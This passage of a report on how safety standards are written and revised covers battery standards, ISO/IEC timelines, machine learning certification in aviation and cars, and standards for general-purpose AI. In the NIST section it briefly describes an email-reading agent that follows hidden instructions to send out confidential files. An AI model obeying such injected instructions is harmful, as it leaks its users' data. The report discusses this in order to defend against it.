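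| DO-311 to DO-311A, aircraft lithium batteries | March 2008 to December 2017 | 9 years 9 months | The Boeing 787 battery failures of 2013 |
| NFPA 855, grid battery installation | 2020, 2023 and 2026 | 3 years each | The calendar, with fires influencing the content |
| UL 9540A, battery fire tests | Six editions, November 2017 to March 2026 | 20 months on average | Refinement of a new method, then fires in products with good results |

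The average for UL 9540A doesn't show how uneven the pace of revision has been. UL issued the first four editions by November 2019 and the fifth more than five years later.

A standard can go a long time without revision for reasons other than neglect. Much of DO-178B stayed usable as technology changed because it set objectives for developers without tying them to one programming language or type of computer. Test methods become outdated faster because they depend on the size, chemistry and layout of the products being tested. DO-311 is the clearest case of a standard that went too long without revision, because the 787 failures had shown what its tests left out.

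### The new ISO and IEC time limits

ISO committees used to choose a development track for each project. An older ISO planner allowed three years by default and two for an accelerated project, and ISO warned that missing certain dates could lead to cancellation. Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have shared a single set of time limits. Their Geneva offices automatically cancel a project after 30 months in the work programme if it has not reached the enquiry stage, where countries vote on a draft, and after 36 months if it has not reached the approval stage, where they vote on the final draft.

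A committee can request one extension of up to 12 months, but only for an International Standard or an amendment to one, not for a Technical Specification or Publicly Available Specification. Preliminary work items must reach the proposal stage within 24 months. According to Rossi, committees have until April 2027 to deal with items that already existed.

A project could take about six years and eight months without breaking any of these limits. The committee could spend 24 months on preliminary study, 12 weeks on the proposal ballot and 48 months, including the extension, on reaching the approval stage. The Geneva offices then have up to 12 weeks to distribute the final draft, under a clause quoted by Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026). The vote takes six weeks and publication up to six more.

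ISO/IEC also pause their deadlines during interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree. This exception is sensible because committees would otherwise be tempted to skip such testing to meet the deadline. Pfund found that interlaboratory testing was missing from SAE's battery cargo test.

The limit may still influence what a committee writes. If members cannot agree on a hazard in time, they can leave it out, much as SAE's committee narrowed its scope to one type of cell. That gets a usable test published sooner, but someone has to start another project to cover the omitted hazard.

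### Stability dates

ISO members review each International Standard at least every five years, in a process called systematic review. According to Rossi, ISO will replace this process from 1 May 2027 with stability dates, which IEC already uses. A committee expects a document to remain unchanged until the end of the year given as its stability date. It chooses that year based on how mature the subject is and what changes it can foresee.

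International Standards follow the same timetable as Technical Specifications, with at most five years for a first edition and up to 12 for each confirmation. Before each period ends, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A standard that nobody changes may now come up for review in year 5 and not again until year 17, whereas the old rule required reviews by years 5, 10 and 15.

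The committee can start a revision at any time and can bring the date forward. The change therefore gives a well-run committee more freedom to concentrate on the documents that need attention, but it also removes a safeguard against a committee that has lost interest or whose members prefer the existing text. National bodies must have ways to collect outside feedback, which offers some protection.

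A committee has limited options for a small, urgent change. It can issue a correction only for an error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, not to reflect new knowledge. The new clarification procedure gives users an answer within four weeks of the responsible group accepting a question, but the answer cannot change a requirement. Adding a test for a newly discovered failure mode requires an amendment or a revision. Even if the chair skips the committee draft, the two late-stage votes normally take 18 weeks, plus time to write the text and deal with comments. If a standard already has two amendments, the committee must publish a new edition instead of a third.

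### How long ISO's work takes

ISO's published totals allow a rough estimate of how long its projects last. If the number of active projects is steady, their average duration equals that number divided by the number that leave each year. ISO (2024) counted 4,104 active projects at the end of 2023 and 1,465 documents published that year, which implies an average of 2.8 years. Committees also abandon some projects, and if total departures matched the 1,879 projects that entered that year, the average would be 2.2 years.

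The first calculation gives about 2.2 years for information technology, 2.5 for transport and 3.6 for health and medical equipment. The totals mix new standards with revisions and interim documents, so a full standard on a difficult subject probably takes longer.

ISO documents last much longer than they take to write. ISO (2023) counted 24,610 documents at the end of 2022, and a year later there were 25,111. Since ISO published 1,465 new documents in that year, about 964, or roughly 4 per cent, must have been replaced or withdrawn. At that rate, the average document would last about 25 years. The 2024 figures in ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* imply almost the same rate. Many of these documents cover subjects such as screw threads, which have little reason to change, so the average is a poor guide to how long any one safety standard lasts. It does suggest that deciding when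 to start the next project matters more than shortening a three-year project by a few months.

IEC has also tried shortening the votes. IEC's *Faster standardization for fast-moving technical fields* (2011) explained that the enquiry period had stayed at five months because some countries needed the time to consult their industries. In a pilot, IEC let three committees (electronic components, fibre optics, and audio and video equipment) cut the period to three months. The 2026 Directives set 12 weeks for every subject, which gives a small country less time to find someone who understands a new technology.

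Formal votes cause only part of the delay. Schmidt attributed overruns to members' competing work, unforeseen disputes, and defects found late in drafting, which can force a committee to repeat earlier steps. Schmidt considered the comparison with a company's internal design team misleading because a committee also has to win agreement and write a text that strangers will interpret the same way.

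### Simcoe's study of internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Its working groups need "rough consensus", which means agreement among well over half of the active participants. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines why the groups became slower as the internet became commercial.

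Simcoe took 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 from the IETF's archives and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. On average, a draft that became a standard took 774 days from submission to final revision. The IETF's experimental and informational documents, which go through the same process but receive no endorsement, took 595 days on average.

Simcoe used the unendorsed documents as a comparison group. A slow chair or a complicated subject should delay both kinds of document, but companies have little reason to fight over an unendorsed document, which does not specify what to build. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email addresses on a group's mailing list that belonged to ".com" or ".net" organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then tested whether a higher share delayed standards more than it delayed unendorsed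 documents.

Each extra percentage point of commercial share added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison group. The share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. The effect was strongest in applications and other areas where innovation was rapid. It fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months, perhaps because those authors had less to offer rivals in a compromise.

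The method assumes that nobody fights over unendorsed documents. A group may also give up on a disputed standard and publish it without endorsement, which would make endorsed and unendorsed documents look more alike. Simcoe checked this by using words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft to infer whether it was meant to become a standard. The estimated effect rose to 12.3 days per point, although it was less precise.

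These were compatibility standards, which decide whose products will work together, so the numbers do not apply to standards for battery fires or flight software. The cause probably applies in part, because a stricter fire test also favours some companies over others, and each has a reason to hold out for a rule that suits its product. Removing the companies would deprive the committee of much of its knowledge.

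In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because proposals improve while a committee deliberates. Delay becomes excessive when members gain privately from having their own solution adopted and cannot easily compensate the losers. The model includes only the effects of delay on committee members. Delaying a safety standard also affects people outside the committee, who remain exposed to the hazard until the standard is agreed.

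### Whether faster revision is safer

If a standard stays the same after engineers learn of a hazard, new products can have the same hazard. DO-311 was not revised for almost five years after the Boston fire, and in that time a manufacturer could meet it without simulating an internal short circuit. The FAA could add special conditions for each aircraft, which reduced the danger. Where no single regulator can do that, as with grid batteries, each local fire official has to decide what evidence to accept.

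Frequent revision may require manufacturers to repeat expensive tests. It also means buyers have to check which edition a certificate refers to, as they will while UL's fifth and sixth editions are both in use.

A committee on a three-year cycle may build on the last edition's changes before it can tell whether they worked. Suppose builders complete 1,000 battery sites under a new edition, and that under the old rules each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire each year. Over three years, the committee should expect three fires if the new rules make no difference and 1.5 if they halve the rate. One fire or none would be weak evidence of improvement, because that would happen about 20 per cent of the time even if the new rules had no effect.

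Frequent revision is easier to justify when a test can supply the evidence. Engineers can burn an enclosure and compare the temperatures with those from an earlier design without waiting years for accidents. So it is reasonable to revise a fire test every year or two while laboratories are still learning from it, and to change rules more slowly when only service experience can show whether they work. A known, severe hazard is an exception, because a cautious rule based on little evidence may be better than leaving people exposed.

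### When the law cites an old edition

A new edition of a standard does not change a law that names the previous one, so officials have to update the law each time the committee revises the standard. A city that takes four years to adopt each edition of a standard revised every three years will always be enforcing a superseded edition.

The lag between a standard's release and its adoption by a regulator differed greatly for the two aircraft battery standards. The FAA required new models to meet DO-311 by April 2011, about three years after RTCA finished it, but adopted DO-311A within about three months of its release. The FAA's long involvement in that revision probably helps explain the faster adoption.

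Forklift trucks are an extreme case of a regulation citing an outdated standard. In February 2022 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed to update its workplace rule, which still cited a 1969 edition of the design standard. OSHA generally does not penalise employers who follow a newer standard that protects workers at least as well, so the old reference mostly set a minimum and did not prevent employers from using better trucks. But an employer who bought a truck that met only the 1969 edition would still have complied.

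In the EU, each new edition of a harmonised standard needs its own citation in the Official Journal. The European standards for the AI Act, which are already late, will need this citation, and so will each revision.

A regulator can shorten the lag without handing lawmaking power to a private committee. It can keep the safety aim in law and list accepted standards in a document that is easier to update, as the FAA does with its orders. The regulator still has to read each new edition and decide whether it is better.

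### What incident-led revision needs

A committee can respond to accidents only if it hears about them. Airlines must report accidents, and independent agencies investigate and publish their findings. Makers of grid batteries in the United States had no duty to report theirs, and EPRI could assign a cause to fewer than a third of the incidents it knew of. Reports of near misses, such as insulation alarms like those that preceded the Elkhorn fire, could also show a committee a common fault before it caused more fires.

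The committee also needs to know enough about the cause to choose a remedy, though its understanding can be incomplete. The finding that thermal runaway could spread between the 787's cells was enough to justify a whole-battery test, but a rule to prevent short circuits from starting would have required the missing explanation of what caused them.

A partial explanation of a failure can also mislead, as it did when battery failures during the 787's development led the companies to add protection against faulty charging. A committee that revises its standard around the latest accident may make the same mistake for a whole industry.

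Finally, someone must have a duty to act. US law requires the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The department can refuse a recommendation but must give reasons. RTCA has no such duty, and the requirement does not guarantee quick action. The FAA adopted DO-311A more than five years after the Boston fire. For grid batteries, the stricter explosion rules in NFPA 855 came more than six years after the McMicken explosion, and cities and states then had to adopt them.

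ISO and IEC let a committee open a revision whenever it considers a change necessary, but they do not require one after an accident. A committee could adopt its own requirement when it sets a stability date. For example, it could resolve to bring the date forward and hold a review within 90 days of any report that a compliant product has failed in a way the standard does not cover.

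## Machine learning in aircraft and cars

In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, set up a joint committee to write the main standard for machine learning in aircraft. As of early December 2026, the standard still appears to be unpublished.

In machine learning, engineers choose a general form of program, called a model, rather than writing out the rules it follows. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The most common kind of model, the neural network, can have millions of weights.

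### Why learned models break the software rules

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can trace each part of a flight program back to a requirement. A reviewer can't do this with a neural network. Its code is short and repetitive, multiplying inputs by weights, adding the results and passing the sums on. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and engineers can't point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41.

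Measures of test coverage also stop being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons, the units that do the adding, to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. In the ground spoiler example, the stricter tests exposed the programmer's mistake because they had to exercise the decision that contained it. In a network, the same mistake would be spread across many weights.

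If engineers train a network on landing records to decide when to raise the spoilers, and none of the records includes a wet runway with a shifting wind, the network will still produce an answer for such a landing. Reviewers who checked the code and its test coverage would not find the problem, because it is in the data. For a task such as recognising a runway in a camera image, the examples largely replace detailed requirements, since nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway.

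The older standards still work at some assurance levels. *ARP4754A*, the main standard for aircraft systems, sets goals for what a system must do, not how its parts work. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concluded that developers can meet these goals for learned components using standard methods. At level D, the lowest level with any objectives, DO-178C does not call for low-level requirements or a set amount of code coverage. The worst conflicts between the standards and machine learning start at level C.

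Some engineers think this leaves little need for new rules. An industry speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that certifiers should judge a feature by what it does and how it affects system safety, whatever technique its developers used. That works if testers can cover the feature's behaviour. With ordinary code, they can see that the program treats all airspeeds between two limits alike, so a few tests stand for the whole range. They can't assume this of a network, where a small change to an image may produce a very different answer.

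### Seven years of committee work

The joint committee (G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE) began by documenting the problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, a 61-page "statement of concerns" published on 30 April 2021. It reviews the existing aviation standards and explains where they do not fit machine learning. AIN (2021), an aviation news service, reported that the document also surveys AI techniques and possible uses, and proposes a staged plan for writing a new standard.

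This was a sensible first document for a committee that did not yet know what to require, because members could agree on what was wrong with the old rules without committing any company to a new test. Regulators could use it too, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both the FAA and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, endorsed its concerns.

The committee's taxonomy of AI techniques came much later, in December 2024, when the committee had already been drafting its rules for years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), or AIR6987, is 25 pages long and deliberately contains no guidance or objectives. At a meeting in Brazil a year earlier, about 40 members in the room and more than 100 online had worked on draft 5B of the rules, according to SAE Update (2024).

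The standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it under an earlier number, AS6983, as a process standard for products "Implementing AI". The current title is narrower and covers only machine learning. The prefix also changed from AS, which SAE uses for aerospace standards, to ARP, which it uses for recommended practices, a less settled kind of document.

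The first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting that August. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026, so it had to deal with about eight comments every working day to finish in time. Meanwhile, EUROCAE held a 45-day public consultation that invited more comments.

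The expected publication date kept slipping. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of a first public version. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. On 2 October 2026 the EUROCAE working group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. No notice of publication seems to have followed.

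Engineers are already using the draft as an interim document, although neither body has approved it as one. The 2024 surveillance paper describes a detector developed by following the draft's steps, and *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the 2025 consultation text.

### The draft's method

The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers and assessors treat it as a single item. For a runway detector, it might include the code that resizes the camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a box around the runway. The ordinary standards apply outside that boundary, which keeps the new rules from spreading to software that already has good ones. The boundary also gives assessors a definite object to examine.

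Before using the draft, engineers do a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways the aircraft function could fail and how severe each failure would be. The result sets the assurance level, which determines how many of the draft's objectives apply and how much evidence each one needs. If the constituent needs a level above C, the developer cannot use the draft.

Development then follows a W-shaped process. Ordinary software development is often drawn as a V, with requirements refined down one side and tests building back up the other. The draft adds another V before it for the learned part, in which developers write the constituent's requirements, collect and check data, train the model, and verify it against the requirements. Only then do they turn it into flight software and hardware under DO-178C and its hardware equivalent.

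The committee also had to decide what counts as a correct model. Its presentation treats a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, much as DO-178 does. But it also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error, so a model can count as correct even though it is expected to be wrong on some inputs. Testing can verify a threshold such as 99.9 per cent, unlike the failure rates that DO-178 leaves out, but that threshold is far below the reliability that a critical aircraft function needs, so the rest of the aircraft has to handle the remaining errors.

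An average can also hide a systematic failure. A detector that always misses one unusual style of runway marking can still score 99.95 per cent if that style appears in one test image in 2,000.

### A runway detector, step by step

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. The 2024 surveillance paper sets out the draft's workflow in six steps, which would apply to such a detector as follows:

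1. **Set the system's operating range.** Engineers describe the conditions in which the whole landing system may work. In the 2026 paper these are clear daylight without fog or other bad weather, a runway with distinctive markings, nothing blocking the view, and only one runway on which the aircraft could be making its approach.
2. **Set the constituent's range and requirements.** They translate those conditions into quantities the network will meet, such as distances, angles and brightness, and set thresholds for its performance.
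3. **Build the dataset.** They collect images that cover this range and remove those outside it. Images of one runway are very similar, so they must put each runway wholly in either the training set or the validation set. A random split would place near-copies in both, and the network would appear to recognise new runways when it was remembering old ones.
4. **Train and verify the model.** They choose a network, train it and measure its performance on images that it has not seen.
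5. **Describe the trained model exactly.** The description fixes the weights and calculations, so that programmers can reproduce them.
6. **Implement it on the aircraft's computer.** That computer is smaller than the machines used for training and may round numbers differently, so engineers must check that the detector still performs as it did.

In Step 1, the 2026 paper based its operating range partly on convenience, namely what its image-generating tool could produce. The range also excludes fog, when pilots would most need help finding a runway.

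Step 4 depends on how many independent trials the images represent. Suppose the threshold is one missed runway in 1,000 images. By the same calculation as for test hours, about 3,000 test images without a miss would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system meets it. But if the 3,000 images come from 100 landings, with 30 almost identical frames from each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would show only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent.

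A rate per image must also be converted into a rate per flight. If misses were scattered at random, one bad frame in 1,000 would hardly matter, because the next frame would correct it. If they cluster, the detector might lose the runway for the whole of one approach in 1,000, which on two-hour flights is once in 2,000 hours. Regulators usually expect a failure with major consequences, which calls for level C, to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, so the detector would fail about 50 times too often to be used alone. The aircraft would need another way to find the runway, or a reliable way to detect that the runway had been lost.

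The paper is mainly about runtime monitors, which check a model while it is working. A monitor that recognises fog could warn the crew to ignore the detector. One that checks only the network's apparent confidence is weaker, because a network can produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

### What the first issue leaves out

The committee limited the first issue to what it could agree on.

| Limit | What remains without a standard |
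|---|---|
| Supervised learning only, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as well as unsupervised learning and generative AI |
| No learning after the model enters service | Systems that adapt to an aircraft or its crew in flight |
| Level C or below | Functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, such as primary flight control |
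| No human factors or information security | How far crews will rely on a model's output, and how to stop someone from tampering with its training data |

Two of these limits reduce what the committee has to understand. Supervised learning provides a right answer for each example, so engineers can count errors, and a frozen model behaves the same way throughout its service as in its final test. The cap at level C, like the 25 psi limit on cast-iron boilers, restricts how much harm an unexplained failure can do, but it does not make the network any easier to understand.

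Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. Publishing for level C lets companies and regulators gain experience where mistakes do less harm, and the limits are easy to check. A committee could instead have waited, or covered every level in language vague enough for everyone to accept.

The cap makes the hazard assessment decisive, however, because a manufacturer can use the standard if it rates a failure as major but not if it rates it as hazardous. That gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the milder rating, and an underestimate was at the root of the 787's battery problem. Above level C, an applicant can still propose its own method to a regulator, but other companies may never see what the two agreed.

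The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue, and EUROCAE expects a report on the omitted subjects in June 2027. That report will serve roughly the same purpose as AIR6988 did for supervised learning. If rules followed it after the same interval, they would appear in early 2033, but the work should go faster because there is already a standard to extend. EUROCAE expects the collection of worked examples in June 2027 too, six months after the target date for the standard they explain.

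### What EASA and the FAA accept

Regulators have set similar limits. EASA said at first that it would accept only offline supervised learning and would not allow learned components at assurance level A or B. It also refused to lower a component's assurance level merely because the component was part of a larger system.

EASA has since started to write rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them and implements requirements of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). EASA told the aviation training press (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal "deliberately sets boundaries" by limiting criticality at first and by forbidding safety-related systems to learn during operation. Updates must come from offline training and a documented change process.

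Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it wanted humans to remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. EASA's middle category goes further than the association wants, since it includes systems that act automatically under human oversight.

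EASA's proposed rules cover both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but the first issue of the industry standard, ARP6983, covers only supervised learning. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and advanced automation. Companies working on those techniques have EASA's draft guidance but no consensus standard to follow. EASA was also worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking, and each delay makes that more likely.

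The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Its main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network. The function was at level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating range, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper.

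This is a real approval of a learned component, but an unusually easy case. The network imitates an existing calculation, so engineers could presumably work out the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. A runway detector can be checked only against images that people have labelled. Cofer, one of the three people who described the project as a valuable pathfinder, works for Collins.

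The FAA also has doubts about ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both within its operating range and outside it
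- expected error when it makes predictions
- statistical confidence in its outputs
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

For the runway detector, sensitivity might mean how far the box moves when the image gets slightly darker. The FAA's objection is reasonable, since a company could manage its data perfectly and still train a poor model. But measurements cannot entirely replace process requirements, because they are only as good as the test data. The draft's rules for collecting and separating data make the measurements believable.

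The FAA seems not to have turned these ideas into general policy. It stated in *Technical Discipline*, a web page last updated in July 2024, that the safety of systems that keep improving through machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Yet on 28 September 2026 it had no draft aircraft-certification policy of any kind open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*. Until the two regulators accept a common standard, a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for such manufacturers, advise companies to build learned components that can meet the stricter regulator's requirements on each point.

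### Cars and industrial equipment

When ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800, car makers were already selling vehicles that used neural networks to interpret camera images. Limiting AI to minor functions, as in aviation, would have excluded products on the road, and the document sets no such limit. Its committee instead divided the subject by type of error, and has since proposed a two-part successor.

Suppose a car's camera system fails to detect a pedestrian. A stray particle may have corrupted the chip's memory, which is a random hardware failure, or a programmer may have made a mistake in the code that prepares the image. Engineers can handle both largely with the methods of ISO 26262, the existing standard on malfunctions. But the chip and the code may also work as designed while the network fails to recognise someone carrying a large umbrella. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this an output insufficiency, and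 extends the approach of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, to the training of the model.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle. They treat each dataset as a product with its own requirements, checks and maintenance, so having too few examples of pedestrians with umbrellas counts as a defect to fix. They must then write an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting evidence after the car is on sale. The document covers more dangerous functions than the aviation draft does. But as in ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets the numerical targets, and so makes the hardest decision, which is how many missed pedestrians are too many.

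For industrial equipment, IEC 61508's tables of software techniques recommend against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO and IEC returned to the subject in January 2024 with a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, which sorts AI technology by whether known methods can show that it is safe.

| Class | Do known methods work? | What a developer can do |
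|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, the existing functional safety standards are enough | Follow those standards |
| II | The existing standards are not enough, but other methods can show that the technology has the properties it needs | Add those methods |
| III | No known set of methods is enough | Keep it out of the safety function |

A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line would probably be in Class I. Many image-recognition networks would be in Class II if the developer can define the operating range and test the network well across it. A model that keeps changing itself in service may be in Class III.

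The report combines these classes with levels of use. AI may make decisions within a safety function, or developers may use it only as a tool to design one. It may also sit outside the safety function but affect it indirectly, for instance by steering a machine into danger so often that the emergency stop has to work more often than its designers expected. At the lowest level, engineers have separated the AI so that it cannot affect safety, and a Class III technology is therefore acceptable.

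Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a Technical Specification, so it can contain requirements, which the report could not. ISO and IEC planned it in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

Sorting by available methods has an advantage over a fixed list of permitted techniques, because a technology can move from Class III to Class II when researchers find a way to verify it, without a change to the standard. It also leaves more room for argument, because a developer who wants to use a network has an incentive to judge the available methods good enough for Class II, and an assessor may have little evidence to the contrary. An aviation inspector deciding whether ARP6983 applies has simpler things to check, such as whether the training examples had labels and whether the model can change in flight.

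## Standards for general-purpose AI

Unlike a runway detector, a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single task for an assessor to check. Customers may use the same model to draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question, so its developer can't define an operating range in the way that ARP6983 or ISO/PAS 8800 calls for.

As of early December 2026, no consensus standard appears to set a level of safety that a general-purpose AI model must reach. The main documents cover organisations that make or use AI, or AI products for sensitive uses. The most specific rules for model developers are in a European code that no standards committee wrote.

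| Document | Kind | State | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard | Published December 2023 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Technical Specification, giving guidance | In development in July 2026 | Risks in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US government guidance | Published January 2023, with a generative AI supplement in July 2024 | Organisations that develop or use AI |
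| NIST "zero drafts" | Preliminary texts for standards bodies to develop | Outlines published in 2025 | Testing AI, and documenting models and data |
| EN 18286 | European harmonised standard | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems |
| prEN 18228 and related texts | Draft European standards | Drafting or consultation | High-risk AI systems |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the EU's AI Act | Published July 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models |

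As of July 2026, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 documents and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Only two of the major projects it lists have generative AI in their titles, and both offer guidance.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like the better-known ISO 9001 for quality. An organisation that follows it must:

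1. decide which of its AI activities the system covers, and adopt a policy on AI
2. set criteria for acceptable risk and assess its AI against them
3. assess how its AI could affect individuals and society
4. choose controls to reduce the risks, and justify which of the 38 controls in an annex it has included or left out
5. monitor the results, carry out internal audits and correct any shortcomings.

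An outside auditor can certify the organisation, normally for three years with annual checks. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

The standard does not require a model to pass any test, reach any level of accuracy or stay below any level of capability. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that patients ask about drug doses. One company accepts one dangerous answer in every 100,000 replies, and the other accepts one in every 1,000. Both could hold the certificate if they had justified their criteria and followed their own procedures. Customers learn from the certificate that the company has a system for managing risk, but not how much risk remains.

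A certificate of this kind covers the management system, so it can also outlast the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025. A company certified this way can replace its models several times without being certified again each time.

The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management rules but judged it unsuitable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the two systems. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The possibility that a chatbot will lose customers by refusing too many harmless requests is a risk in ISO's sense but hardly in the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations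 to assess harm to individuals, but they decide how much that harm counts.

### NIST's framework, zero drafts and work on agents

NIST has been less ambitious with AI than it was in the attempts to standardise software development that Choi described. Its AI Risk Management Framework groups advice under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For the drug-dose chatbot, mapping would mean working out who will use it and how a wrong answer could hurt them. Measuring could mean having pharmacists grade a sample of answers, and managing could mean sending some questions to a human. Governing would mean giving a named person the authority to withdraw the product.

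The framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The more specific 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions.

NIST consulted the public on drafts of both documents but made the final decisions itself, without a vote. This makes the documents easier to revise but also more open to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

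NIST began its zero drafts pilot in March 2025 to speed up consensus standards without replacing them. Its staff collect comments, write a preliminary text and pass it to a standards body, which then follows its usual process and can change anything. People who could not afford to join a committee can comment early, and the committee starts with a text to discuss. The drawback, as with Schmidt's advice to start from a draft solution, is that whoever writes the first text strongly influences the rest. A zero draft on testing also can't supply missing knowledge, so the committee would still have to decide whether a good test score predicts good behaviour in use.

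In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security. In a related project, NIST asked how an organisation should identify an agent and limit what it may do for a user. An agent that reads a company's email might find a message with hidden instructions to send out confidential files. Engineers don't fully understand why a model follows such instructions, but they have decades of experience in restricting which files a program can open. A committee could therefore write useful rules on access well before it could write rules on the model's judgement.

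### Europe's request and the missed dates

Europe has gone furthest in asking a standards committee for requirements that carry legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. On 22 May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, which was not yet law. The Commission's guidance on AI standards lists ten areas covered by the request: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

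These standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They apply to a general-purpose model only indirectly, when somebody builds it into such a system.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that one too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

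The original timetable was optimistic. It allowed about 23 months for ten subjects, while an average information technology project takes about 26, judging by ISO's totals. The committee also had to start work before legislators had settled the Act's wording. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their scope.

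### The October 2025 measures

In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work adopted what they called exceptional measures, with the aim of making the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
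- If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a calendar presented at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen set strict time limits for resolving comments.

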